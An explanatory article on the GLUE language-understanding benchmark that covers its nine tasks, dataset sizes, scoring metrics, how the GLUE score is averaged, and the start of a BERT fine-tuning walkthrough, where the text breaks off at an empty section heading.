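# The GLUE benchmark: its nine tasks, the fine-tuning protocol, and the use of MNLI checkpoints for small tasks

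## What is GLUE and why was it built?

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a set of nine English-language tasks for testing models that process text. In each task, the model must assign a label or a number to a sentence or a pair of sentences. For example, it may have to judge whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions mean the same thing. A model's GLUE score is the average of its scores on the nine tasks. Six researchers from New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind released the benchmark in April 2018. Their paper, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), describes its design.

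Three of the nine tasks have only a few thousand training examples each. They are MRPC (do two news sentences mean the same?), RTE (does one text imply another?) and STS-B (how similar are two sentences?). Many papers start these three from a model already trained on MNLI, another, much larger GLUE task. This can raise scores, but it can also make two results look comparable when they are not. To understand the practice, it helps to know what GLUE's designers expected, which differs from what happened within six months of the release.

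### How a model learns a task

These models are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose output depends on millions of numbers called weights. Training a network means showing it examples and making small changes to the weights to reduce its errors.

A *pretrained model* is a network that has been trained at length on ordinary text before it is trained on any labelled task. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to write labels. BERT, a model from Google, is the standard example. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) took about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the original piece in each chosen position. To do this well, the network has to learn a lot about grammar and about which words go together.

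BERT is an *encoder*, a model that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers). It reads the whole text at once, so its representation of each word can depend on the words on both sides. One of the vectors, attached to a special marker at the start of the input, represents the whole input.

*Fine-tuning* is the second round of training, on the labelled examples of one task. The researcher adds a *task head*, a small output layer that converts the encoder's vector into a label or a score, and trains the head and encoder together. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million weights and produces vectors of 768 numbers, so a head that chooses among three labels adds only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights. These start at random values, while the encoder's weights start at their pretrained values.

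A dataset for such a task usually has three parts. The model learns from the *training set*. Researchers keep the *development set* out of training and use it to choose settings, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. They compute the final score on the *test set*, and that score is trustworthy only if nobody has used the test set to make choices.

Fine-tuning results also depend on chance, because the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples are random. A *random seed* is a number that determines both, so the same seed reproduces the same run and a different seed gives a somewhat different model. The difference can be large on small datasets. Devlin and colleagues found that the larger version of BERT sometimes trained unstably on them, so they ran it several times and kept the run that did best on the development set.

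Four of GLUE's nine tasks take the form of *natural language inference* (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides how the two are related. For the premise "The bakery on Mill Street closed early on Tuesday because its oven broke," the hypothesis "The bakery's oven stopped working" is labeled *entailment* because it follows from the premise. "The bakery stayed open late on Tuesday" is labeled *contradiction* because it cannot be true if the premise is true. "The owner bought a new oven the next day" is labeled *neutral* because it may or may not be true. Some datasets, including RTE, merge contradiction and neutral into a single "not entailment" label.

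### What the 2018 release contained

The idea for GLUE goes back to the autumn of 2017. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, Sam Bowman, the senior member of the New York University group, thought computers had become decent at narrow jobs such as translation without understanding much of what they read, and he wanted measurable evidence either way. Wang and colleagues argued that most models of the time were built for one task and did badly on text unlike their training data, whereas people handle many kinds of text for many purposes.

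Bowman also wanted to help researchers from outside the field choose language tasks. In slides from a later talk, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman (2020) noted that these researchers increasingly tried out new techniques on language tasks, but did not always choose tasks that language specialists still regarded as open problems. GLUE would give them a ready-made selection, with metrics and code.

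The group assembled GLUE from nine existing datasets, two of which they converted to a new format. They also built a website with a public leaderboard. To get a score, a researcher runs a model on the test examples, whose labels GLUE does not distribute, and uploads the predictions. Because researchers upload only predictions, they can use any method and any software, and the organisers can limit how often people consult the test set. This safeguard is stronger for some tasks than for others, because Wang and colleagues had privately held test data for only four of the nine, and the remaining datasets had been public before GLUE existed.

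The release also included a hand-written diagnostic set, meant to show which linguistic phenomena a model handles badly, and baseline results for a range of existing methods.

### The bet on shared knowledge

GLUE was deliberately built from tasks with very different amounts of training data. MNLI has about 392,000 training examples, and QQP, a collection of question pairs from Quora, has about 363,000. MRPC has roughly 3,500, RTE has about 2,500, and WNLI, the smallest, has fewer than a thousand.

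Wang and colleagues argued from this inequality that a benchmark averaging over large and small tasks, with equal weight for each, should reward systems that share knowledge between tasks. A network trained from scratch cannot learn entailment from RTE's 2,500 examples, but RTE and MNLI are nearly the same task, so a system that carried over what it learned from MNLI would have a head start on RTE. The rules did not require sharing. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that anyone could train nine separate models and submit their combined predictions, but they expected such entries to lose on the small tasks, where "a more unified approach should prevail."

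The main form of sharing GLUE was designed for is *multi-task learning*, which means training one network on all the tasks together. The term "multi-task" appears in the paper's title. In the multi-task baselines, the nine tasks share one encoder, and each has its own output classifier. At each training step, the program picks a task at random, with probability proportional to its training set size, and updates the shared weights using examples from that task.

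Two other projects from 2018 had related aims but made different choices. One was *SentEval* (Conneau and Kiela, 2018), a Facebook toolkit for testing sentence vectors. Conneau and Kiela built it because every group was evaluating its vectors with its own scripts, on datasets so small that minor differences in set-up could change the results. The toolkit keeps a trained encoder fixed, uses it to produce one vector per sentence, and trains only a simple classifier on top. For a pair of sentences, the classifier receives the two vectors, their difference and their product.

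That is a clean test of the vectors, but it excludes methods that compare the words of two sentences directly. The encoder processes each sentence in a pair separately, so "closed early" in one can be compared with "stayed open late" in the other only after each sentence has been reduced to a single list of numbers. Models at the time could make direct comparisons with *attention*, a mechanism that weighs each word against the others, and this improved their accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite the leaderboard of SNLI, an older inference dataset, where in April 2018 the best attention-based model reached 89.3% accuracy and the best model limited to sentence vectors reached 86.3%. They also found that SentEval focused too heavily on sentiment and that some of its tasks were too close to solved to distinguish between good systems. GLUE accepts any model that can process one or two sentences and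 return an answer.

*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) introduced decaNLP, a benchmark that unified its tasks much more than GLUE did. It recast ten tasks, as different as translation, summarization and writing database queries, as question answering. In an NLI example, the premise becomes the context, and the hypothesis, followed by "entailment, neutral, or contradiction?", becomes the question. A single network with no task-specific parts handles all ten tasks.

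Their results suggest that, in 2018, requiring one network to handle every task hurt performance on some of them. Their network scored 72.8 on MNLI when they trained it on that task alone and 69.2 when they trained it on all ten with their best schedule. On English-to-German translation, the score fell from 25.5 to 13.7, but on extracting relations of a kind absent from the training data, it rose from 15.6 to 34.7. GLUE kept to simple outputs, excluded text generation, and let researchers decide how much their tasks should share.

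### GPT and BERT

The first evidence on whether joint training helps was mixed. In the original version of their paper, Wang and colleagues found that joint training did no better overall than training separate models. In the final version, the best jointly trained baseline averaged 70.0 and the best separately trained one 66.5. Both used a recurrent network (one that reads word by word) with attention and pretrained word vectors from ELMo.

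The average doesn't show which tasks the gain came from. The table compares these two baselines with the two models that soon outperformed them, using test-set results for the largest task and four of the small ones. Higher scores are better throughout, and the maximum is 100.

| Task (measure) | Training examples | Baseline, tasks trained separately | Baseline, tasks trained jointly | GPT | BERT, large version |
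|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 392,000 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| CoLA (correlation) | 8,500 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
| STS-B (correlation) | 5,700 | 52.5 | 72.3 | 80.0 | 86.5 |
| MRPC (F1) | 3,500 | 80.2 | 84.4 | 82.3 | 89.3 |
| RTE (accuracy) | 2,500 | 50.4 | 58.9 | 56.0 | 70.1 |

Joint training helped on STS-B, MRPC and RTE, and slightly lowered the score on MNLI. CoLA, which is also small, gained nothing. It asks whether a single sentence is grammatical, which has little in common with comparing two sentences. So, at least for these models, the argument was right about small tasks that are related to a larger one. However, Wang and colleagues did not tune the settings for each task, and a separately trained model might have done better with tuning. The 50.4 on RTE is chance level for a task with two possible answers.

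In June 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained a network to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it on each task separately. It scored 72.8 on GLUE, compared with the previous best of 68.9. It did much better than earlier systems on the larger tasks, but on MRPC and RTE it scored below the jointly trained baseline, a far weaker network in other respects. Radford and colleagues noted the shortfall on RTE and thought their model would probably benefit from multi-task training too, but they did not pursue the idea in the paper.

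In October, Devlin and colleagues introduced BERT, which they also fine-tuned separately for each task. Its larger version beat all earlier systems on all eight tasks they reported, including the small ones. They left out WNLI because they considered it problematic. The official GLUE score rose to 80.5. Bowman told Quanta Magazine that "the general reaction in the field was incredulity."

GLUE was designed with multi-task learning in mind, but it had become a test of pretraining followed by separate fine-tuning, which its rules had always permitted. A year later, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues judged in *SuperGLUE*, the paper describing GLUE's successor, that the lack of restrictions on architecture and sharing had suited the new methods well. Those methods also fit the goal as Bowman stated it in 2020. He wanted a model that already understands English when it starts on a new task, and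 he did not require that understanding to come from other labelled tasks, so it could come from unlabelled text, as BERT's did.

BERT's victory over the baselines is little evidence against joint training, because BERT was much larger and had far better pretraining. A more informative test would compare a jointly trained BERT with separately trained ones, but Devlin and colleagues did not report one. They started from the same pretrained model for every task and fine-tuned a separate full copy of the network on each, so whatever one copy learned from MNLI's 392,000 sentence pairs never reached the copy trained on RTE's 2,500. Before the end of 2018, Phang and colleagues improved the results by fine-tuning BERT first on a task with plenty of data and then on the small task. Starting MRPC, RTE and STS-B from a model fine-tuned on MNLI is the same idea.

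In late 2026, researchers still use GLUE to compare ways of making fine-tuning more efficient. *Mixture of Latent Recursions for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) and *From What Is Used to What Is Missing* (2026) use it to test variants of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. *AdamPM* (2026) uses it to compare optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training.

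## What do the nine tasks ask, and how are they scored?

Two of GLUE's nine tasks involve a single sentence (CoLA and SST-2). Three test how close two sentences are in meaning (MRPC, QQP and STS-B), and four test whether one text follows from another or answers it (MNLI, QNLI, RTE and WNLI). The answer is a number in STS-B and a label in the other eight tasks, of which only MNLI has more than two labels.

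The sizes in the table come from Hugging Face's *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*, the documentation for a ready-made copy of the data, except for the size of WNLI's training set, which comes from Wang and colleagues. Definitions of the metrics follow the task descriptions.

| Task | Source of the text | Training | Development | Test | Balance of answers | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
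| CoLA | linguistics publications | 8,551 | 1,043 | 1,063 | 70.5% acceptable | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | film reviews | 67,349 | 872 | 1,821 | roughly even | accuracy |
| MRPC | online news | 3,668 | 408 | 1,725 | 68% equivalent | accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | questions on Quora | 363,846 | 40,430 | 390,965 | 37% equivalent | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | news, captions, forums | 5,749 | 1,500 | 1,379 | scores from 0 to 5 | Pearson and Spearman correlation |
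| MNLI | ten genres | 392,702 | 9,815 + 9,832 | 9,796 + 9,847 | about a third each | accuracy on two test sets |
| QNLI | Wikipedia | 104,743 | 5,463 | 5,463 | even | accuracy |
| RTE | news and Wikipedia | 2,490 | 277 | 3,000 | roughly even | accuracy |
| WNLI | hand-written puzzles | 634 | 71 | 146 | even in training, 35% entailment in test | accuracy |

The four tasks with private test labels are CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI. The GLUE website accepts only two submissions per user per day.

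### Single sentences: CoLA and SST-2

CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, tests whether a model can tell a grammatical English sentence from an ungrammatical one. For example, "They can sing" is labeled acceptable and "many evidence was provided" unacceptable. Ungrammatical sentences are rare in ordinary text, but linguists often invent them because a theory of grammar has to account for what speakers reject as well as what they accept. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, gathered 10,657 examples from 23 publications. The largest source, an undergraduate syntax textbook, supplied 1,965 of them. Wherever possible, the label is the judgment the original author printed beside the sentence.

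Linguists often build their examples in near-identical pairs to isolate a single rule. Warstadt and colleagues illustrate this with the acceptable "What did Betsy paint a picture of?" and the unacceptable "What was a picture of painted by Betsy?" The two share most of their words, so knowing which words a sentence contains helps very little in judging whether it is acceptable.

Warstadt and colleagues left out sentences that are odd only because of how the world works, sentences that break schoolbook rules (such as the one against ending with a preposition), and sentences with made-up words, because these flaws have little to do with a speaker's grammar. They also replaced rare words by hand, changing "unscrews" to "detaches" in one example, so that a model would not fail merely because it lacked the vocabulary. The remaining errors are in word forms, sentence structure, or the kinds of subject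 and object that a verb allows.

All the training sentences come from 17 of the 23 publications. The development and test sets each draw about half their sentences from those 17 and half from the other six. This split was meant to measure separately how well a model generalizes to new sentences and to new authors and topics. GLUE merges the two halves and reports one score.

SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film review text that human annotators labeled for sentiment. GLUE uses the version with two labels, positive and negative. The training data includes fragments as well as whole sentences. For example, the fragment "hide new secretions from the parental units" is labeled negative.

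One of GLUE's original baselines represents a sentence by the average of its word vectors, which discards word order. It scored 80.0 on SST-2 and 0.0 on CoLA. Words such as "dull" or "delightful" strongly indicate a review's sentiment, but they don't show whether the sentence is grammatical.

### Similarity and paraphrase: MRPC, QQP and STS-B

MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, consists of sentence pairs that a program extracted from online news. Annotators decided whether the sentences in each pair meant the same thing. In one pair, both sentences say that a man named Amrozi accused his brother of distorting his evidence. They differ only in how they mention that he called his brother "the witness." Annotators labeled this pair "equivalent," as they did 68% of the corpus.

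In QQP, the model decides whether two questions posted by users on Quora, a question-and-answer website, are equivalent. 37% of the pairs are. Some of the rest are easy to reject, such as one that pairs "How is the life of a math student?" with a question about preparing for a language exam. Unusually, QQP's test set is larger than its training set.

In STS-B, the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, a model rates how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5, rather than answering yes or no. Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, selected the pairs from six years of an annual competition on the same task. A score of 5 means that the sentences are completely equivalent, as with "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin." A score of 1 means that they share only a topic, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Five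 crowdworkers scored each of the pairs written in 2017, and the label is the average of their scores, so values such as 1.8 occur.

That was the label for "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe." Five of the competition's best programs scored the pair between 3.2 and 5.0. Pairs like this, with almost the same words but different meanings, help show whether a program measures similarity in meaning or only counts shared words.

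Published descriptions of STS-B differ on its scoring scale and the size of its training set. Wang and colleagues give the scale as 1 to 5, whereas Cer and colleagues define it as 0 to 5. This doesn't affect results, because the correlations that GLUE uses don't depend on where a scale starts. Wang and colleagues list 7,000 training examples, while Cer and colleagues list 5,749, as does *MosaicBERT* (Portes and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a version of BERT that trains faster. The training file has 5,749 pairs. The larger figure probably includes the 1,500 pairs in the development set, which would bring the total to 7,249, and a paper that mentions "7k" has probably copied the number from GLUE's own table.

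STS-B's three parts also differ in their mix of text. Forum posts make up 8% of the training pairs, 25% of the development pairs and 18% of the test pairs, and each part takes them from a different forum collection. The development and test sets include 250 pairs of image captions from the 2017 competition, none of which are in the training set. Both sets therefore contain text from sources not used in training, and a gain on the development set may not fully carry over to the test set.

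### Inference: MNLI, QNLI and RTE

Williams, Nangia and Bowman created the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI) because SNLI, the main inference dataset of the time, took all its premises from image captions (*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, 2017). Captions describe simple visible scenes, so they rarely involve time, belief or possibility.

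Williams and colleagues took premises from ten kinds of American English, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction. They showed each premise to one of 387 crowdworkers, who wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely correct given the premise (entailment), one that might be correct (neutral), and one that was definitely incorrect (contradiction). Because each premise has one hypothesis of each kind, the three labels are almost equally common, and always guessing the most common one gives an accuracy of about 36%. The drawback is that people writing sentences on request fall into habits of wording that a model can exploit.

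For the development and test sets, four more workers labelled each pair, and the final label is the one that at least three of the five people chose. For example, the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" and the hypothesis "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later" have the final label contradiction, although one of the four chose neutral. For 1.8% of pairs, no label got three votes. Standard evaluations leave these pairs out, so the two development sets have 9,815 and 9,832 pairs instead of 10,000 each.

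MNLI has two development sets and two test sets because only five of its ten genres appear in the training data. The *matched* sets cover those five: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone calls and travel guides. The *mismatched* sets cover the other five, which include face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters and the official report on the attacks of September 11, 2001. Results on the mismatched sets should show whether a model has learned inference in general or only in familiar kinds of text.

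The change of genre made little difference to early models. The strongest one that Williams and colleagues tested scored 72.3% on the matched test set and 72.1% on the mismatched one, and GLUE's best baseline scored 74.1% and 74.5%. Many papers report only the matched figure, which loses little information for models like these. However, both sets come from the same crowdworkers following nearly the same instructions, so similar scores don't measure how well a model would handle inference problems written by other people.

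QNLI comes from SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which annotators wrote questions that Wikipedia paragraphs answer. A SQuAD model has to find the answer in the paragraph. For QNLI, Wang and colleagues paired each question with each sentence of its paragraph, and the model decides whether the sentence contains the answer. GLUE calls a yes "entailment," although a question cannot strictly follow from anything. For the question "When did the third Digimon series begin?", one candidate sentence describes the darker tone of the series *Digimon Tamers* but gives no date, so the label is "not entailment."

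Pairing alone would have produced a poor test, because most sentences in a paragraph do not answer the question and many share hardly any words with it, so a program could do well by counting shared words. Wang and colleagues therefore discarded pairs with little overlap and selected the rest with a simple similarity measure based on averaged word vectors. They kept all the pairs in which the sentence most similar to the question was *not* the answer, then added an equal number of cases in which the most similar sentence was the answer but another sentence came a close second. The resulting pairs are evenly split between yes and no answers, and similarity to the question no longer reliably identifies the answer.

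Even so, the first release of QNLI had a flaw that let a model solve an easier task than the intended one. Wang and colleagues replaced the data but did not explain the flaw. It may have been that a model could compare candidate sentences with each other. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) uses such comparisons, training its model to rank the sentence containing the answer above the other candidates for the same question. Ranking is easier than judging a sentence in isolation because the model only has to decide which candidate has more evidence, not how much evidence is enough. Whether or not this was the flaw, a QNLI score obtained by ranking measures performance on a different task from one obtained by classifying each pair separately.

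The sizes a paper reports can help identify which release it used. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.qnli*, part of a software library for training neural networks, downloads a file named "QNLIv2" with 104,743 training pairs and 5,463 test pairs. Wang and colleagues' table lists 108,000 and 5,700, which are probably the sizes of the first release. The sizes are not conclusive, since a later paper may have copied the old numbers while using the new file.

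RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment) combines data from the first, second, third and fifth of a series of annual competitions. The fourth was not publicly available, and the sixth and seventh had a different format. The text comes from news and Wikipedia. In one example, the premise is "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet," the hypothesis is "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq," and the label is "not entailment."

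Some of the competitions used three labels and others two, so RTE merges neutral and contradiction into one label. A model that has learned MNLI's three labels has therefore already learned RTE's distinction, as well as the one between neutral and contradiction. RTE has fewer training examples than test examples, and its development set has only 277 pairs, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.36 percentage points.

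These datasets don't all number their labels the same way, so the numbering needs checking before a trained model is moved from one to another. In the copy that Hugging Face distributes, entailment is 0 in MNLI, QNLI and RTE but 1 in WNLI. A program that treats 0 as entailment in all four would mark every correct WNLI answer as wrong.

### WNLI, the smallest task

WNLI is based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about pronouns. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a survey of work on these puzzles, gives this example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Grammatically, "they" could mean either group, but readers choose the councilmen because they know something about permits and protests. If "feared" were changed to "advocated," they would choose the demonstrators. The puzzle writers looked for sentences like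 this, in which one word or phrase decides the answer and simple word statistics don't help.

Wang and colleagues turned each puzzle into an inference task by replacing the pronoun with each candidate in turn. The original sentence is the premise, and the hypotheses are "The city councilmen feared violence," which follows from it, and "The demonstrators feared violence," which does not. In the original puzzle, one of the two candidates is right, so a model only has to pick the better one. WNLI removes this information by presenting each hypothesis separately. According to the survey, the examples become much easier if researchers convert them back into a choice between candidates.

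The training set has 634 examples by GLUE's count and 635 by Hugging Face's. It overlaps heavily with puzzles that had long been public. The 146 test examples come from unreleased puzzles, based on fiction books, that the original challenge's creators shared privately with the GLUE team.

The development set is misleading because some of its hypotheses also appear in the training set with a different premise and the opposite label. For example, the hypothesis "Ana took home the trophy" follows from the invented sentence "Ana beat Ruth, so she took home the trophy," but not if "beat" is changed to "lost to." If the first version is in the training set and the second in the development set, a model that has memorised the hypothesis and its label will get the second one wrong.

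A neural network can easily memorise WNLI's 634 training examples, as GLUE's own baselines show. Two of the six jointly trained baselines scored 9.9% on the WNLI development set (7 of 71 correct), and the best of the six scored 32.4%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so models that did this much worse must have learned something, evidently the training answers. Three of the six separately trained baselines scored exactly 56.3% (40 of 71), as expected if they gave the same answer to every example.

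The test set has no such trap, but its labels are unbalanced, with 95 of the 146 hypotheses not following from their premises. Always answering "not entailment" therefore gives 65.1% accuracy. No baseline beat that, so Wang and colleagues entered 65.1 for all of them. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) reported that no existing model had beaten 65.1%, although people scored 95.9%.

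*Human vs. Muppet* (2019), a study of how well people do on GLUE, attributed models' poor results on WNLI to their difficulty learning from few examples without superficial cues to rely on. Some researchers concluded instead that the task itself was faulty, but people's accuracy on WNLI was among their highest on the nine tasks, which would be unlikely if the test data were bad. Results in 2019 also supported the study's explanation. Wang and colleagues reported in the SuperGLUE paper that new methods, which generated additional training examples automatically, had reached 90.4% within a few months.

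WNLI's test set is sound, as the results of people and later models show, but its development set is poor for choosing settings because models score worse on it when they fit the training data. Many papers that use ordinary fine-tuning, including *MosaicBERT*, leave WNLI out and report an average over the other eight tasks.

### The metrics

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are correct. It works well when the labels are about equally common, as in SST-2, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. When one label is much more common than the others, a model can get high accuracy by always choosing it, so GLUE uses other measures alongside accuracy or in place of it.

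For a task with two labels, one of them counts as "positive," and every answer falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a positive example that the model labels positive, and a false negative (FN) is a positive example that it labels negative. A true negative (TN) is a negative example that it labels negative, and a false positive (FP) is a negative example that it labels positive. In these terms:

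accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

*F1*, which GLUE uses for MRPC and QQP, combines two other quantities. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of the model's positive answers that are right. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of positive examples that it finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of them is low, and it simplifies to:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

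F1 does not count true negatives, which is useful when positive examples are rare and the goal is to find them. It is less useful for MRPC, where 68% of the examples are positive. A program that calls every pair equivalent has a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.68 / 1.68, or 81%. GLUE's separately trained baseline with attention and ELMo scored 80.2, which is no evidence that it had learned anything about paraphrase. The jointly trained version scored 84.4, only a few points above the program that always answers "equivalent".

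CoLA needs a measure that gives no credit for always choosing the commoner label. Suppose that a test set has 700 acceptable sentences and 300 unacceptable ones, close to CoLA's actual proportions, and that a model gives these answers:

| | 700 acceptable sentences | 300 unacceptable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "acceptable" | 520 (TP) | 120 (FP) |
| Model answers "unacceptable" | 180 (FN) | 180 (TN) |

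The model has learned something, since it accepts 74% of the good sentences and only 40% of the bad ones. Yet its accuracy is (520 + 180) / 1,000 = 70%, the same as a program that accepts every sentence. F1 wrongly ranks the model (78%) below the program (82%).

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) avoids this problem:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the model in the table, the coefficient is (520 × 180 − 120 × 180) / √(640 × 700 × 300 × 360) ≈ 0.33. For the program that accepts everything, TN and FN are both zero, which makes the top and bottom of the fraction zero, and the coefficient is set to 0 by convention. The coefficient runs from −1 (every answer wrong) through 0 (no relation between answers and labels) to 1 (every answer right). Warstadt and colleagues point out that answers unrelated to the labels score 0 on average, however unbalanced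 the labels are.

GLUE multiplies the coefficient by 100 to list it beside the other scores, but the result is not the percentage of sentences a model got right. A model with a score near the best baseline's 33.6 on CoLA may well be right 70% of the time, as in the table.

STS-B has no right or wrong answers to count, only numbers that lie closer to or further from the human scores. *Pearson correlation* measures how nearly the model's scores and the human scores fall on a straight line. If x stands for the model's scores, y for the human scores, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, then:

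r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

*Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, with the lowest score becoming 1, the next lowest 2, and so on. It depends only on whether the model puts the pairs in the right order. Suppose people gave four sentence pairs the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gave them 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 5. The Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is the same. The Pearson correlation is 0.89 because the model's last score is too high to fall on a straight line with the others.

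Neither measure requires the model's scores to be on the same scale as the human labels. Scores between 0 and 1 can correlate perfectly with labels between 0 and 5. The Matthews coefficient is Pearson's correlation applied to two variables that each take only two values.

F1 also depends on how common positive examples are. The best baseline's accuracy on QQP was almost the same on the development set (84.6%) as on the test set (84.3%), but its F1 fell from 79.6 to 63.1. On the test set, errors made up 15.7% of the pairs, so an F1 of 63.1 implies that true positives made up 13.4%. Even if every error was a missed equivalent pair, equivalent pairs could make up at most 29.1% of the test set. On the development set, the same calculation puts true positives alone at 30.0%. Equivalent pairs must therefore be rarer in the test set, so QQP F1 scores from the two sets are not comparable.

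### From task scores to the GLUE score

The GLUE score is the unweighted average of the nine task scores. If a task has two metrics, or two test sets as MNLI does, its score is their average. The table shows this calculation for the best original baseline, a jointly trained recurrent network with attention and ELMo word vectors.

| Task | Test results | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 33.6 | 33.6 |
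| SST-2 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| MRPC | 78.0 accuracy, 84.4 F1 | 81.2 |
| QQP | 84.3 accuracy, 63.1 F1 | 73.7 |
| STS-B | 74.2 Pearson, 72.3 Spearman | 73.25 |
| MNLI | 74.1 matched, 74.5 mismatched | 74.3 |
| QNLI | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| RTE | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| WNLI | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| Sum | | 630.25 |
| GLUE score (sum ÷ 9) | | 70.0 |

Averaging all 13 results directly, without first averaging within each task, would give 71.7, because the four tasks with two results each would count double. Leaving WNLI out of the nine-task average would give 70.6. The change is larger for a model that does well on the other tasks. If a model averages 85 on the other eight and gets the standard 65.1 on WNLI, its nine-task score is 82.8.

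A program that ignores the text and gives one fixed answer for each task would average about 40 on GLUE, more than half of the best baseline's 70. It would get 0 on CoLA and STS-B, about 50 on SST-2, QNLI and RTE, about 36 on MNLI, 65 on WNLI, roughly 74 on MRPC (the average of 68 and 81) and at least 35 on QQP.

The lowest of the other baselines, averaged word vectors, scored 58.9. Wang and colleagues trained each model three times and submitted the run that did best on the development set. They also tested five existing methods that turn a sentence into a fixed vector, training only a classifier on top. Results varied greatly by task, so models with averages near 65 could have quite different strengths. On CoLA, the best of these methods, GenSen, scored 7.7, while networks trained on the task itself reached 35.0. On STS-B, GenSen scored 79.3 by Pearson correlation, ahead of the best directly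 trained baseline at 74.2. Both fell short of the 81.0 that Cer and colleagues had recorded in 2017 for a system that combined neural networks with hand-designed measures of similarity. On RTE, no baseline reached 60%.

The GLUE score weights all nine tasks equally, so a gain of nine points on any one task raises the score by one point. Because WNLI has 146 test examples and MNLI has 19,643, one correct answer in WNLI raises the score as much as about 135 correct answers in MNLI.

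Including WNLI can change which method comes out ahead. With attention and ELMo, the jointly trained baseline averaged 67.3 on the nine development sets, and the separately trained one averaged 67.9. Without WNLI, the averages are 72.9 and 69.4, which puts joint training clearly ahead. The order changes because WNLI's development set misled the jointly trained model, which scored 22.5% on its 71 examples, against 56.3% for the separately trained model.

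Researchers put so much effort into MRPC, RTE and STS-B because every task has equal weight in the GLUE score, regardless of the size of its training set. The nine training sets contain about 950,000 examples. MNLI and QQP account for 80% of them but only two ninths of the score. MRPC, RTE and STS-B together have 11,907 examples, or 1.3% of the total, but account for a third of the score, or three eighths when a paper leaves out WNLI.

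## How is a model fine-tuned on GLUE, step by step?

The procedure is nearly the same for every GLUE task. A tokenizer turns each example into one sequence of word pieces, the encoder turns the sequence into vectors, the task head produces an answer, and the training program adjusts the weights to bring that answer closer to the label. Later encoders have mostly followed the procedure used for BERT in 2018. Researchers differ much more in how many settings they try and which of the resulting scores they report.

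### From a sentence pair to an answer

Take the premise "The bakery on Mill Street closed early on Tuesday because its oven broke" and the hypothesis "The bakery's oven stopped working," with the label entailment. BERT reads the two as a single sequence:

(start marker) The bakery on Mill Street closed early on Tuesday because its oven broke (separator) The bakery's oven stopped working (separator)

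The tokenizer splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000, so a rare word becomes several common fragments. For each piece, BERT looks up three learned vectors and adds them. One represents the piece itself, one its position in the sequence, and one whether it belongs to the first or second sentence. Examples in CoLA and SST-2 have only a first sentence.

The sequence then passes through the encoder's layers, 12 in the smaller BERT and 24 in the larger. In each layer, attention recomputes each piece's vector from the vectors of all the pieces in both sentences, so the vector for "stopped" can use information directly from "broke."

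The last layer outputs one vector per piece, but a classification head uses only the vector at the start marker. BERT's pretraining also used this vector to predict whether the second of two passages followed the first or came from a random place. Devlin and colleagues warn that the vector is still not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning. The prediction task may not matter much. When Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, repeated BERT's pretraining without it, accuracy on MNLI was 84.7%, against 84.0% with it. RoBERTa, their improved version of BERT, omits the task.

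The head multiplies the start marker's vector, c, by a table of weights, W, that has one row per label. This gives one score per label:

z = Wc

The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

If the scores for the bakery pair are 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −1 for contradiction, the probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, so the model predicts entailment.

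The size of such a head depends on the length of the vectors, not the encoder's depth. *NeoBERT* (2025) describes an encoder with 28 layers and 250 million weights, more than twice as many weights as the smaller BERT. Its vectors are the same length as that BERT's, so a head of the same kind would be no larger.

### From an answer to new weights

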